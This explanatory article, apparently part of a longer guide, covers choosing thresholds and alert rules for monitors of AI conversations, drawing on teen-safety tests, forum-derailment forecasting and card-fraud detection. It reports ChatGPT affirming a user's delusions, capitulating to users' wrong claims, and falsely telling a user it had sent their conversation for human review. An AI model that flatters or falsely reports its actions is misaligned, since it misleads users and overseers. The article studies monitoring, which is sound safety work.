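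Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) leads with the second account. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, but dividing two by 251 would give a misleading recall because a parent needs to hear about a crisis only once or twice. Counting ChatGPT accounts is more informative. Both of the long-used accounts raised an alert, and none of the new ones did.

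OpenAI disputes the results. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company says much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it uses this time to check the adult's identity, and that it has committed to alerting parents within an hour once the accounts are linked. The institute replies that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts, but it does not say how many accounts.

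If the alerts were active on 13 accounts, a result of zero would mean that the true recall for such conversations was at most about 21% (at 95% confidence). If they were active on only five, it could be as high as 45%. The linking delay could also explain the apparent effect of history, because the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks. But a process that takes hours doesn't easily explain an alert that arrived three days late, and even 45% recall would be poor for explicit talk of suicide.

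The delay may leave a teenager in danger during the first few hours, but acting sooner risks linking the account to the wrong adult, which could expose private disclosures to a stranger or an abuser. Telling the right parent can also do harm. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that contacting him would put her in danger. Contacting him would add to the harm, so e in the formula would be negative and no probability would justify it. The system would have to contact someone else.

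The institute also checked whether ChatGPT itself pointed teenagers to help. After the teen version launched, ChatGPT named a hotline, a professional or another medical resource in 74% of its replies to the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. It also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. The institute warns that teenagers who keep seeing needless referrals may stop reading them, though it did not test this. If the system is more likely to offer help for ADHD than in a crisis, the problem is poor discrimination between the two, which a different threshold would not solve. However, 30 prompts on one subject are too few to show how widespread the problem is.

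A miss can also happen after the monitor raises an alert. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. According to the security writer Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the province alleges that the company flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police. No court has tested the claims. If they are true, the error lay in the stricter standard for referring a case outside the company.

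### Sensitive or strict

The best argument for sensitive thresholds is that some failures do far more harm than a false alarm. When the response is automatic and easy to reverse, such as switching models for one reply, a precision of 5% may be acceptable. Sensitive thresholds also give some protection when the monitor scores new kinds of failure too low, and they bring in labelled examples from the middle of the scale that a monitor alerting only at 60% would never collect.

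Strict thresholds make more sense when the response needs a person's attention. In the worked example, five reviewers can spend ten minutes on each of 250 alerts. If the operator lowers the threshold to 2% without hiring anyone, the reviewers have about eight seconds for each of 17,750 alerts. Those alerts include 850 failures instead of 150. But if reviewers recognise fewer than 18% of them at that speed, they catch fewer failures than they would with the strict threshold. The cost-based rule assumes that each alert gets the same response however many there are, which soon stops being true with human reviewers.

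Drastic responses also need a strict threshold, because an operator cannot undo a report to the police. Operators should be especially careful with the highest scores, where calibration usually rests on only a few labelled failures. If the monitor assigns a 60% risk to conversations when the true rate is 10%, switching models is a minor nuisance, but nine in ten of the people reported to the police would have done nothing wrong.

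Much of the disagreement arises because errors harm companies and users differently. After a dangerous miss, a company may face a lawsuit or lose access to its market, whereas each false alarm is a small burden that falls mostly on users. If the company considers only its own losses, it will tend to set thresholds for violence and cyberattacks too low. For capitulation, it would probably set the threshold too high, because it would hear about the annoying interruptions but almost none of the misses. A user who has just won an argument about boiling water is unlikely to complain and may even rate the exchange highly, as users did in the study of Claude conversations.

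## When to raise an alert in a long conversation

A monitor produces a new score after every turn, and each score is another chance to raise a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is 1% per turn and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n turns is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives 5% for five turns, 18% for 20 and 63% for 100. To keep the chance at 1% for a 20-turn conversation, the operator would need a rate of about 0.05% per turn.

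### Turns, conversations and users

Errors in the same conversation are rarely independent, because consecutive scores depend on mostly the same text. For example, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% per turn will raise about 200 false alarms across 1,000 harmless conversations of 20 turns each. If the false alarms fall at random, they affect about 182 conversations. But if the monitor reacts only to heated language, and raises an alert on half the turns in 20 heated conversations, all 200 false alarms fall in those 20 conversations.

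Real monitors probably fall in between. The survival-model monitor for capitulation averaged 0.5 alerts per surviving conversation. If the alerts had been spread independently over the eight rounds, about 40% of these conversations would have had at least one, but only 19% did.

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without its unit. A reviewer who reads whole conversations cares about the rate per conversation, while a user whom the system interrupts ten times cares about the rate per turn. The rate per user is higher than the rate per conversation. If 2% of harmless conversations trigger a false alarm, and conversations are independent, someone who has 100 harmless conversations a year has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

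Base rates, like error rates, can be measured per message or per user. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages and among 0.07% of the people who used it in a given week. An operator who combined the per-user base rate with per-message error rates would overstate the odds that an alert was correct by a factor of seven.

### Four rules for combining scores

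The simplest rule, the maximum rule, raises an alert as soon as any score crosses the threshold, so only the highest score matters. A moving average smooths out isolated high scores, and another rule requires several high scores in a row.

The fourth rule, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, comes from factory quality control, where the statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. It adds up the amounts by which the scores exceed a reference level k, and never lets the total fall below zero:

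Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

Here sₜ is the score at turn t, and the system raises an alert when the total C exceeds a limit. Scores below k reduce C, so an old spike gradually stops counting.

The comparison below applies all four rules to the boiling-water conversation, in which the model weakens at turn 7, recovers at turn 8 and fails at turn 9. The threshold is 0.50 for the single score, the three-turn average and each of two scores in a row. For CUSUM, k is 0.20 and the limit is 0.50.

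| Turn | Score | Average of last three | High scores in a row | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.63 (alert) | 0.43 | 1 | 0.69 (alert) |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.64 (alert) | 1 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 2 (alert) | 2.26 |

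The maximum rule and CUSUM give two turns of warning. The moving average raises its alert in the failing turn. The rule that needs two high scores in a row is one turn late, because the recovery at turn 8 resets its count. CUSUM keeps rising at turn 8, since 0.38 is still above the reference level. Even if every later score had been 0.02, CUSUM would have taken three more turns to fall back below its limit.

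Other patterns separate the rules more sharply. These are the turns at which each would first raise an alert:

| Scores over ten turns | Maximum | Three-turn average | Two in a row | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score of 0.65, the rest 0.05 | That turn | Never | Never | Never |
| 0.35 throughout | Never | Never | Never | 4 |
| 0.60 and 0.10 by turns | 1 | Never | Never | 3 |
| 0.05 up to turn 7, then 0.60 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

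The maximum rule is the only one that catches a failure confined to one turn, such as a single lie, but also the only one triggered by a stray high score. Only CUSUM catches prolonged moderate risk. The average and the two-in-a-row rule both miss cases where the model repeatedly gives in and recovers.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the slower rules because they would also raise fewer false alarms at these settings. With a threshold of 0.40 instead of 0.50, the moving average would have raised its alert at turn 7 too. For a fair comparison, every rule should be adjusted to raise the same number of false alarms per conversation before recall and lead time are compared.

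Combining scores helps most when each score is noisy or covers only the latest turn. If a forecast already made full use of the conversation so far, averaging it with older forecasts based on less of the conversation would not improve it. The operator would still have to decide whether to act now or wait for another turn. Research on arguments between people has studied that decision most directly.

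### Forecasting personal attacks

Researchers have been forecasting personal attacks in online discussions since 2018, mainly with two collections. One contains 4,188 discussions between Wikipedia editors, labelled by crowdworkers. The other contains about 20,000 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit debate forum. A discussion in the Reddit collection counts as derailed if a moderator removed its last comment for rudeness or hostility. In both collections, half of the discussions derail.

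Forecasting an attack is much harder than recognising one that has already happened. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained the same small language model on the Wikipedia discussions with and without the final comment. It was right 95.5% of the time with the final comment and 65.4% without it. Their best forecasting accuracy fell from 71% with everything but the last comment to 65% with the first four comments and 56% with the first two, where guessing would give 50%.

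*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, the 2025 benchmark, compared 13 forecasters on Change My View. The oldest design, CRAFT, had an accuracy of 62.8% and a false-positive rate of 55.5%. The best, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma2, had an accuracy of 71.0% and a false-positive rate of 34.2%. All of them used the maximum rule, so a single high score was enough to forecast that a discussion would derail. In a user study of ConvoWizard, a tool that warns people about rising tension as they write a reply, 62% of users called false alarms a common problem.

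### Credit for withdrawing a forecast

Under the maximum rule, it makes no difference whether the score falls after an alert. The benchmark therefore adds a measure called forecast recovery. A recovery occurs when the forecaster predicts an attack at some point but no longer predicts one just before the final comment. It is correct if the discussion stays civil and incorrect if an attack follows. With CR correct recoveries and IR incorrect ones among N discussions,

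recovery = CR/N − IR/N

| Forecaster | Correct | Incorrect | Recovery | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 12.0% | 7.1% | +4.9 | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.1% | 5.2% | +2.9 | 34.6% |
| Gemma2 9B | 8.4% | 6.6% | +1.8 | 34.2% |

The recovery measure detects differences that barely show up in accuracy. When the researchers prevented their best forecasters from using the earlier conversation, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, but recovery fell by about six and became negative.

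A forecaster can also get a high recovery score by raising more false alarms, because it then has more to withdraw. One that never raised a false alarm could not score above zero. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* gives CRAFT the highest score of the 13 forecasters, although it raised by far the most false alarms. Half of the discussions stayed civil, and CRAFT raised false alarms in about 28% of all discussions. It withdrew 43% of those alarms, while Gemma2 raised far fewer and withdrew 49%.

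Operators would learn more from separate figures for the share of false alarms withdrawn and the share of true alerts withdrawn. These are about 47% and 14% for Mistral, and 49% and 17% for Gemma2. Withdrawing an alert is also useful only if the response to it can be undone, which is true of a warning light but not of an operator's interruption.

### Nine volunteers against the model

If many alerts are going to be withdrawn, it may be better to wait before raising them. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues at Cornell tested whether people wait. Nine student volunteers read Change My View discussions one comment at a time. After each comment, they could either predict an attack or reveal the next comment. They got a derailed discussion wrong if they had not predicted the attack by the last comment before it. After each discussion, they learned whether they had been right. After a warm-up, each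 volunteer judged two rounds of ten discussions, half of which derailed in each round. The volunteers judged 84 different discussions in all.

In the second round, the volunteers' false-positive rate was 15.6%, compared with 36.2% for Gemma2 on the same discussions. The volunteers caught 55.6% of the attacks, while Gemma2 catches about 76% on the full test set. Their overall accuracy was about 70%, close to the model's. They had improved with practice: in the first round, their false-positive rate was 24.4% and they caught 48.9% of the attacks.

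Each round had only 45 judgements of civil discussions, and false positives fell from 11 to seven. With so few judgements, the true rate after the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. The volunteers would still raise false alarms less often than the model, but not necessarily half as often.

The volunteers acted at lower tension than the model did, so they were not simply demanding more tension before predicting an attack. The model's own score averaged 0.61 when they predicted an attack and 0.72 when the model raised an alert. They also chose different moments to act. The score fell at the next comment after 61% of the model's alerts, but after only 24% of the volunteers' alerts. Kim and colleagues conclude that people hold back when they expect tempers to cool.

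Part of that gap would appear even if the volunteers had no such foresight. The model raises an alert when its own score is unusually high, and because the score is noisy, an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The volunteers never saw the score, so their choices do not have this bias. A fairer comparison uses only the model's false alarms. The score fell after 71.6% of all false alarms and after 78.6% of the ones the volunteers avoided, a much smaller gap.

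### Simulating the next reply

Kim and colleagues turned the idea into a rule. Whenever the score crosses the threshold, a language model trained on the same forum writes ten possible next comments, and the forecaster scores the discussion with each one added. If at least eight of the ten bring the score back to the threshold or below, the system waits for the real comment. Otherwise it raises the alert.

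| Rule | False-positive rate | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at the threshold | 34.3% | 76.1% | 70.9% |
| Wait if eight of ten simulations are calm | 26.7% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| Wait equally often, at random | 30.2% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Higher threshold, chosen on the test data | 26.7% | 66.8% | 70.0% |

The rule seems to pick the right moments to postpone an alert, because the score fell after 83.5% of the alerts it postponed, compared with 55.3% of the original alerts. But raising the threshold would also have achieved most of the drop in false alarms. At the same false-positive rate, simulation adds only 1.6 percentage points of recall, although the threshold was tuned on the test data, which gave it an unrealistic advantage.

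Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the base rate. If half of 1,000 discussions derail, the rule avoids about 38 false alarms but misses about 38 more attacks, so it does more harm than good if a miss is worse than a false alarm. If only 1% derailed and the error rates stayed the same, the rule would avoid about 98 false alarms for each additional miss.

The simulations help more in deciding whether to wait than in estimating risk. When Kim and colleagues averaged the ten simulated scores, or took a majority vote, the false-positive rate rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues did get more accurate forecasts from majority votes, which raised one model's accuracy from 64.5% to 71.4% when the system was told that only one comment remained. A live monitor never has that information. When the system saw only the first two or four comments and was not told how many would follow, simulation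 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in three of four tests and lowered it by 1.5 points in the other.

Two of the Cornell examples show that simulating the next reply can prevent a false alarm but can also make the system miss a real conflict. In both, the score reached 0.65, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited, and the score fell at the next comment. In the first, an argument about Leonardo DiCaprio's relationships, the score had risen because of a pointed question that turned out to be a request for clarification. In the second, an argument about God, the next comment ended with a sarcastic "There, that better?", the quarrel resumed, and a moderator later removed a comment. The score never crossed the threshold again, so the system never raised an alert.

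On the Wikipedia discussions, the rule lowered the false-positive rate less and also lowered accuracy somewhat, and a well-chosen threshold did better. That collection excludes discussions in which a rude comment appeared before the end, so it contains few tense moments from which people recover.

### From quarrels to failures of a model

The largest obstacle to using this rule on AI conversations is that falling tension, usually a good sign in a quarrel, can be a bad one here. When a model capitulates, the user gets what they wanted and the conversation becomes friendlier. A monitor that scored tension would treat turn 9 of the boiling-water conversation as a recovery. The simulations would instead have to predict whether the model keeps its correct answer.

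Even with the right score, waiting could delay the alert until the model fails. Suppose that at turn 7, eight of ten simulated turns had resembled the real turn 8, in which the model returns to the correct explanation. The rule would have waited, the score would have dropped to 0.38, and the alert would have come only at turn 9, when the model failed. Users who keep pushing also give the model repeated chances to fail after it recovers, so looking one turn ahead may be less informative than in a forum where people can lose interest.

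An operator has an advantage over a forum moderator because it controls one of the speakers. The monitored model can write its own simulated replies, so only the user's messages have to be predicted. The operator can also hold each real reply until the monitor has scored it. Waiting one more turn to raise an alert then does little harm, provided the monitor can detect a failing draft and the system can replace it before the user reads it.

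The labels and base rates also differ. A moderator's removal is a public event, but identifying capitulation requires knowing the right answer. All the derailment results come from English discussions in which attacks are as common as civil endings, so the volunteers' error rates are weak evidence of how people would perform on traffic where almost nothing goes wrong.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

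In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The episode lasted about a month and produced more than a million words. With Brooks's permission, the former OpenAI safety researcher Adler (2025) analysed the full transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

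Adler ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. The classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), which introduced the classifiers, calls them imperfect but efficient for studying use on a large scale.

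Almost any alert rule would have fired on these transcripts. If 85% of messages triggered the agreement classifier independently and at a constant rate, even a rule that required ten flagged messages in a row would have fired after about 27 messages on average. The real timing could have been different, because 85% is an average over the month. If ChatGPT agreed less at first, a strict rule might have fired only after Brooks was already convinced.

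The harder question is how often the same rule would fire on everyone else. Agreement is common in harmless conversations, for example when a user asks for small changes to a recipe. Consider a rule that raises an alert when at least 40 of the last 50 messages show unwavering agreement. If messages are independent, the result depends almost entirely on the normal rate of agreement:

| Share of messages that show agreement | Chance that a given block of 50 raises an alert |
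|---|---|
| 85%, as with Brooks | 88% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 50% | about 0.001% |

The rule would be excellent if ordinary conversations were at 50% and useless if they were at 70%. One transcript is not enough to tell which is true, especially one that Adler chose because it had ended badly. It provides no false-positive rate and no estimate of how many similar episodes the classifiers would miss. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes the same pattern in the logs of a wider group of users, where the model answers grandiose or paranoid ideas with affirmation and reassurance. More such cases would improve the estimate of recall, but estimating false alarms requires ordinary conversations scored in the same way.

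Even a good rule would raise mostly false alerts because the base rate is low. Suppose it caught every one of the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and fired on 1% of the rest. Only about one alert in 15 would be correct. These signs describe the user's condition, and the model will have replied sensibly to some of those users, so an even smaller share of alerts would point to a failure by the model.

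The transcripts also contain a briefer kind of failure. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report itself, it falsely told him that it had sent the conversation for human review (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. The false claims took up a handful of messages out of a month's worth, so they would barely change a long average, and the maximum rule would be the right one to use. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of failure needs a separate rule for each.

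An alert rule would have helped only if someone had acted on the alert. When Brooks himself wrote to OpenAI's support team describing severe psychological harm, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

### Harm without an unsafe message

Individual messages looked suspicious in the Brooks case, but *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) argues that people can deteriorate without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe. The signs it describes are compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and attention that narrows to the chatbot. It recommends that evaluators assess each dialogue as a whole and report when warning signs first appear and how they build up.

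This challenges all four rules. If every message scores near zero, no way of combining the scores will produce an alert. CUSUM can help only if the messages score slightly above normal and the monitor keeps its running total when the user opens a new chat. If the total resets to zero every morning, it may never reach the limit during a month-long spiral. Keeping the total across chats means retaining a risk record for each user, which raises privacy problems that scoring a single conversation avoids.

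Short tests may also misrepresent long conversations. Many multi-turn tests last five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin cites a 40-turn OpenAI test on suicide and self-harm in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version stayed more stable. A monitor tuned on five-turn conversations would have no examples of that decline to learn from. The proposed remedy is to check the short tests periodically against much longer conversations and real transcripts.

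The clinicians doubt that a transcript alone is enough to assess risk. Two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. The clinicians propose asking users after a conversation how certain they feel and whether they would consider contrary evidence, then tracking their sleep and behaviour. With consent, researchers could also link donated transcripts to health records.

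They support their argument for a research programme with published cases and clinical experience, but they do not establish how often harm builds in this way or which trajectories predict it. Treating the dialogue as the unit would also make labels much scarcer. A month of conversation can yield hundreds of labelled turns but only one labelled outcome, so a monitor for slow deterioration would need many such months before anyone could check its probabilities.

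## What fraud detection learned about scoring rare events

Like anyone monitoring AI conversations, card companies score enormous numbers of events. Very few are bad, and people can review only a tiny share of them. The card companies' big advantage is that customers often complain when they find a stranger's purchase on their statements.

### How a bank scores a card payment

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industry partner used. It has five layers:

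1. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card. For online payments, this takes a few milliseconds.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent. These rules have to be fast and raise very few false alarms.
3. The payment goes through, and hand-written scoring rules compare it with the customer's history. A payment made less than an hour after one on another continent might score 0.95.
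4. A statistical model estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once, such as the customer's average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchases.
5. Investigators take the payments with the highest scores and phone the cardholders. If they confirm a fraud, the company blocks the card.

In this design, the model's alert comes too late to stop the payment that triggered it but can prevent the next one. Other systems use the score to decide whether a payment goes through. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes one with two thresholds. It approves payments that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to an analyst, who serves as the second stage of a cascade.

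A payment checked by phone gets its label, fraudulent or genuine, within a day or so. For every other payment, the company has to wait to see whether the cardholder disputes it, which can lead to a chargeback (a forced refund). If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, perhaps a month, the company counts it as genuine.

### How rare card fraud is

According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), about one in 6,500 card payments in the European Economic Area in 2024 was fraudulent (17.06 million of 111.05 billion, or 0.015%). Fraud made up a larger share of the value of payments, 0.033%, because the average fraudulent payment was €76, about twice the average for all payments. By number of payments, the fraud rate was 0.068% for remote payments, which are mostly online, and 0.003% for payments in person.

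The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) puts French card fraud in 2025 at 0.047% of the value spent, the lowest rate on record. The rate was 0.124% online and 0.011% in person.

Remote card fraud is therefore about as rare as severe potential for distorted beliefs in Claude conversations (0.076%), and the same arithmetic applies to its alerts. A monitor with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 35% on remote payments and 2% on in-person payments. These fraud rates count only payments that went through, so the share of fraud among attempted payments is probably higher. Likewise, a failure rate measured in live AI traffic leaves out failures that existing safeguards stop.

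### Judging a monitor by the cases people can check

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. For a team like that, the most useful measure is precision among the top k alerts, which is the share of real frauds among the k riskiest cases, where k is the number the team can check. If 40 of the 100 checked cards are fraudulent, the precision is 40%. If there were only 50 fraudulent cards in total that day, even a perfect monitor could not have exceeded 50%.

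The researchers compared models on 54.8 million online payments from 2014 and 2015. The models differed mainly in which labels they learned from, and the older labels were at least a week old.

| Labels used for training | AUROC | Precision by payment | Precision by card |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments from the past week | 0.96 | 63% | 30% |
| Older payments | 0.94 | 57% | 25% |
| Investigators' recent findings | 0.87 | 73% | 32% |
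| Older payments and findings, mixed together | 0.91 | 61% | 25% |
| Two separate models, one for each, averaged | 0.94 | 77% | 37% |

The first model is hypothetical because no company has correct labels for every payment that quickly. It had the best AUROC, but its alerts were less precise than those of the model with the worst AUROC.

As with the deception probes, AUROC is a poor measure of performance at the top of the ranking, the only part investigators see. The company processed about 185,000 payments a day. With an AUROC of 0.96, a randomly chosen fraud ranks below about 7,400 genuine payments on average, and with an AUROC of 0.87, below about 24,000. That difference hardly matters to a team that checks 100 cards, because it comes mostly from frauds the team would never reach under either model. The model trained on investigators' findings had learned from genuine payments that looked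 suspicious, the kind it has to tell apart from fraud at the top of the list.

Precision is much lower when measured by card than by payment because several frauds on one card count as a single detection. A team reviewing conversations should count the same way.

Precision at k has limits that matter more for conversations than for card fraud. It depends on the base rate, and in this data it peaked in the month with the most fraudulent cards, so a higher score may only mean that there was more to find. Ranking a day's cases also means waiting until the day ends, but a monitor that acts during a conversation needs a threshold set in advance. When software responds instead of a person, there may be no natural k, so the operator needs calibrated probabilities.

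### Labels that arrive late or only for alerts

Investigators label the cases that the monitor selected, so a model trained on their findings learns from its own earlier choices. Suppose a bank's monitor gives high scores to large purchases abroad and low scores to small purchases of gift cards:

| | Large purchases abroad | Gift cards |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100 | 1,000 |
| Frauds | 40 | 50 |
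| Payments reviewed | 100 | 0 |
| Frauds found | 40 | 0 |
| Fraud rate according to the labels | 40% | 0% |
| True fraud rate | 40% | 5% |

If the bank counts every unreviewed payment as genuine, the monitor seems to have caught all 40 frauds, a recall of 100%, but its true recall is 44%. A new model trained on these labels would give gift cards even lower scores, and investigators would again review none of them.

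Chargebacks break this cycle. If cardholders dispute 45 of the 50 gift-card frauds over the next month, the labels will show a fraud rate of 4.5%, and the next model can learn the pattern. The correction comes late, and it is incomplete because some people never notice a small theft.

A standard remedy for biased samples is to give more weight to the kinds of cases that were unlikely to be selected. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the model trained on investigators' findings, its precision by payment fell from 73% to 68% on the newer data and from 73% to 59% on data from 2013. They think precision fell because the payments most likely to be selected were also the most likely to be fraudulent, so weighting reduced the influence of the most useful examples. They also used a different type of random forest for this test, which could explain part of the drop. Weighting could not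 help in the gift-card example, because there are no reviewed cases to weight.

Late labels can also make correct alerts look like false alarms. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a day on which a detection system flagged seven merchants linked to 466 suspicious users. Only 81 of those users were known fraudsters at the time, so the system's precision appeared to be 17%. But in a sample of 20 of the others, the platform had deactivated every account, and the case notes pointed to payment fraud. The paper's estimate of the true precision is at least 87%.

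Conversation monitors have the same selection problem, but they have no equivalent of the chargeback to reveal missed cases. A capitulation monitor that reacts to heated language will send reviewers heated conversations, and the operator may never learn how often the model gives in to polite users. Cardholders know whether they bought something, but a user who has been talked into a false belief doesn't know it is false. A month without a complaint is therefore fairly good evidence that a payment was genuine, but almost no evidence that a reply was honest.

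How much this matters depends on the failure. For capitulation on a factual question, a reviewer who has the right answer can label the transcript correctly at any time, because the transcript doesn't change. For manipulation, waiting longer doesn't produce a better label, because even experts disagree about whether a transcript shows it. Random audits can at least show reviewers conversations the monitor would have passed over, as the section on checking a deployed score explains.

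### Different amounts at stake

A missed fraud of €2,000 costs a hundred times as much as one of €20. Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2013), in *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, apply the general cost rule to each payment separately. They assume that an alert costs €2.50, for analysing the payment and contacting the cardholder, and that a miss costs the full amount. The system should therefore raise an alert when

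p × amount > €2.50

| | Payment A | Payment B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €20 | €2,000 |
| Probability of fraud | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss without an alert | €2 | €10 |
| Threshold for this amount | 12.5% | 0.125% |
| Decision | No alert | Alert |

Payment A is 20 times as likely to be fraudulent, but only payment B is worth a phone call.

The researchers tested several rules on 125,000 payments, of which 600 were fraudulent. These are the results for a random forest trained on balanced data:

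| Rule for raising an alert | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No alerts | €148,562 |
| Probability above 50% | €47,669 |
| One threshold, tuned on past costs | €45,504 |
| A miss always costs 100 alerts, raw probabilities | €67,977 |
| A miss costs the actual amount, raw probabilities | €58,165 |
| A miss costs the actual amount, corrected probabilities | €36,634 |

Counting each missed fraud at its actual amount instead of a fixed €250 saved about €9,800, even though €250 was almost exactly the average fraud. Correcting the probabilities for the undersampled training data saved another €21,500. Without that correction, the rule based on actual amounts did worse than a simple 50% threshold. But the correction slightly raised costs for the other two types of model in the study, so the large gain may be specific to this random forest.

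The best rule's recall was almost 25% lower than the tuned threshold's, but it cost €8,870 less because the frauds it missed were mostly small. Anyone comparing the two by recall would have chosen the wrong one.

The stakes in conversations vary at least as much. Giving in about the boiling point of water would probably do little harm, but giving in about a drug dose could kill someone. The amount of a payment is known, whereas a conversation monitor has to estimate the possible harm as well as the probability of failure. The stakes can also change suddenly, for example if a user mentions at turn 12 that the dose is for a child. Roughly dividing subjects into low-stakes and high-stakes is probably more realistic than estimating the possible harm separately for every turn.

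Some cases are too small to review individually. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) studies payments made by AI agents, with a median of $0.007. At an assumed $1 per human review, protecting $18 of payments cost $138, of which $123 went on reviews. The study concludes that a person should review the agent once enough evidence has built up, rather than each payment. A single turn of conversation will rarely justify a person's time either, which is another reason to combine scores over several turns.

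### False declines

The €2.50 rule assumes that a false alarm costs only a phone call. If the system instead blocks a genuine payment, which is called a false decline, the customer may be left at a till with a card that doesn't work. If each false decline costs the bank an extra €20 in lost business, the threshold for a €2,000 payment rises from 0.125% to about 1.1%, and payment B should go through.

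The real cost is uncertain, and the most prominent figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) puts it at $213 billion worldwide in 2025, but also notes that many customers use another card, so the bank loses business but the shop still makes the sale. According to Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024), customers who have had more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. That figure appears to cover all declines, and some of those customers may have stopped using the card because they had no money in the account. Visa's *Fraud and risk* cites a 2026 report on online merchants in which false positives kept rising while fraud fell for the second year running. This is consistent with merchants blocking more payments to prevent fraud, but it doesn't show whether doing so was worthwhile.

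False declines are hard to count because a refused payment can never lead to a chargeback. Unless the customer gets in touch, the bank doesn't find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

Operators of AI models can check blocked cases more easily than fraud teams can, because a blocked draft reply still exists and a reviewer can see whether it really contained a failure. This check works only for detection, because judging a forecast that led to an intervention still requires a randomised comparison.

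### When fraudsters change their methods

Europe's central bankers and regulators credit strong customer authentication, which requires extra proof of identity for many electronic payments, with reducing card fraud. But according to the European Central Bank's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), fraudsters have responded by targeting exempt payments and tricking people into approving payments themselves. In France, this kind of trickery, known as fraud by manipulation, reached €516 million in 2025. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement reports that its share of all payment fraud has doubled in four years, to just over 40%. In one common version, a caller pretends to be an adviser from the victim's bank.

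These figures show that fraud has moved, but not how much less accurate any scoring model became. Old features can stop working because, in a manipulation fraud, the real customer makes the payment, often from the usual phone and with the right password. An investigator's call may not help, because a customer who still believes the fraudster may insist that the payment is genuine. This is the part of card fraud that most resembles manipulation by a chatbot, since the person who would normally supply the label has been deceived.

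Dal Pozzolo and colleagues provide more direct evidence on how model performance changes over time. In their test, ordinary labels took 15 days to arrive. The table shows precision among the 100 cards checked each day.

| Model | 2013 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once and never updated | 20% | 23% |
| Updated daily with the older labels | 24% | 24% |
| Updated daily with all labels from the past 15 days | 27% | 31% |
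| Updated daily with older labels and investigators' findings | 38% | 38% |

Over the ten months of the newer data, the model that was never updated did almost as well as the one updated daily with old labels. Recent labels made a much larger difference. This suggests that much of the useful information about current fraud is lost within about two weeks, and that a model declines more slowly after that. Some of the change comes from genuine customers, who shop differently during the holidays.

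Deng asks how old the evidence can be before a company should stop relying on it. Suppose a bank approves low-scoring payments automatically as long as fewer than 1% are fraudulent. Its labels are 20 days old on average and show that the rate was at most 0.6% at that time. If the rate can rise by no more than 0.01 percentage points a day, it is now at most 0.8%, and the bank can continue. If it can rise by 0.03 points a day, it could now be as high as 1.2%, and people should review the payments instead.

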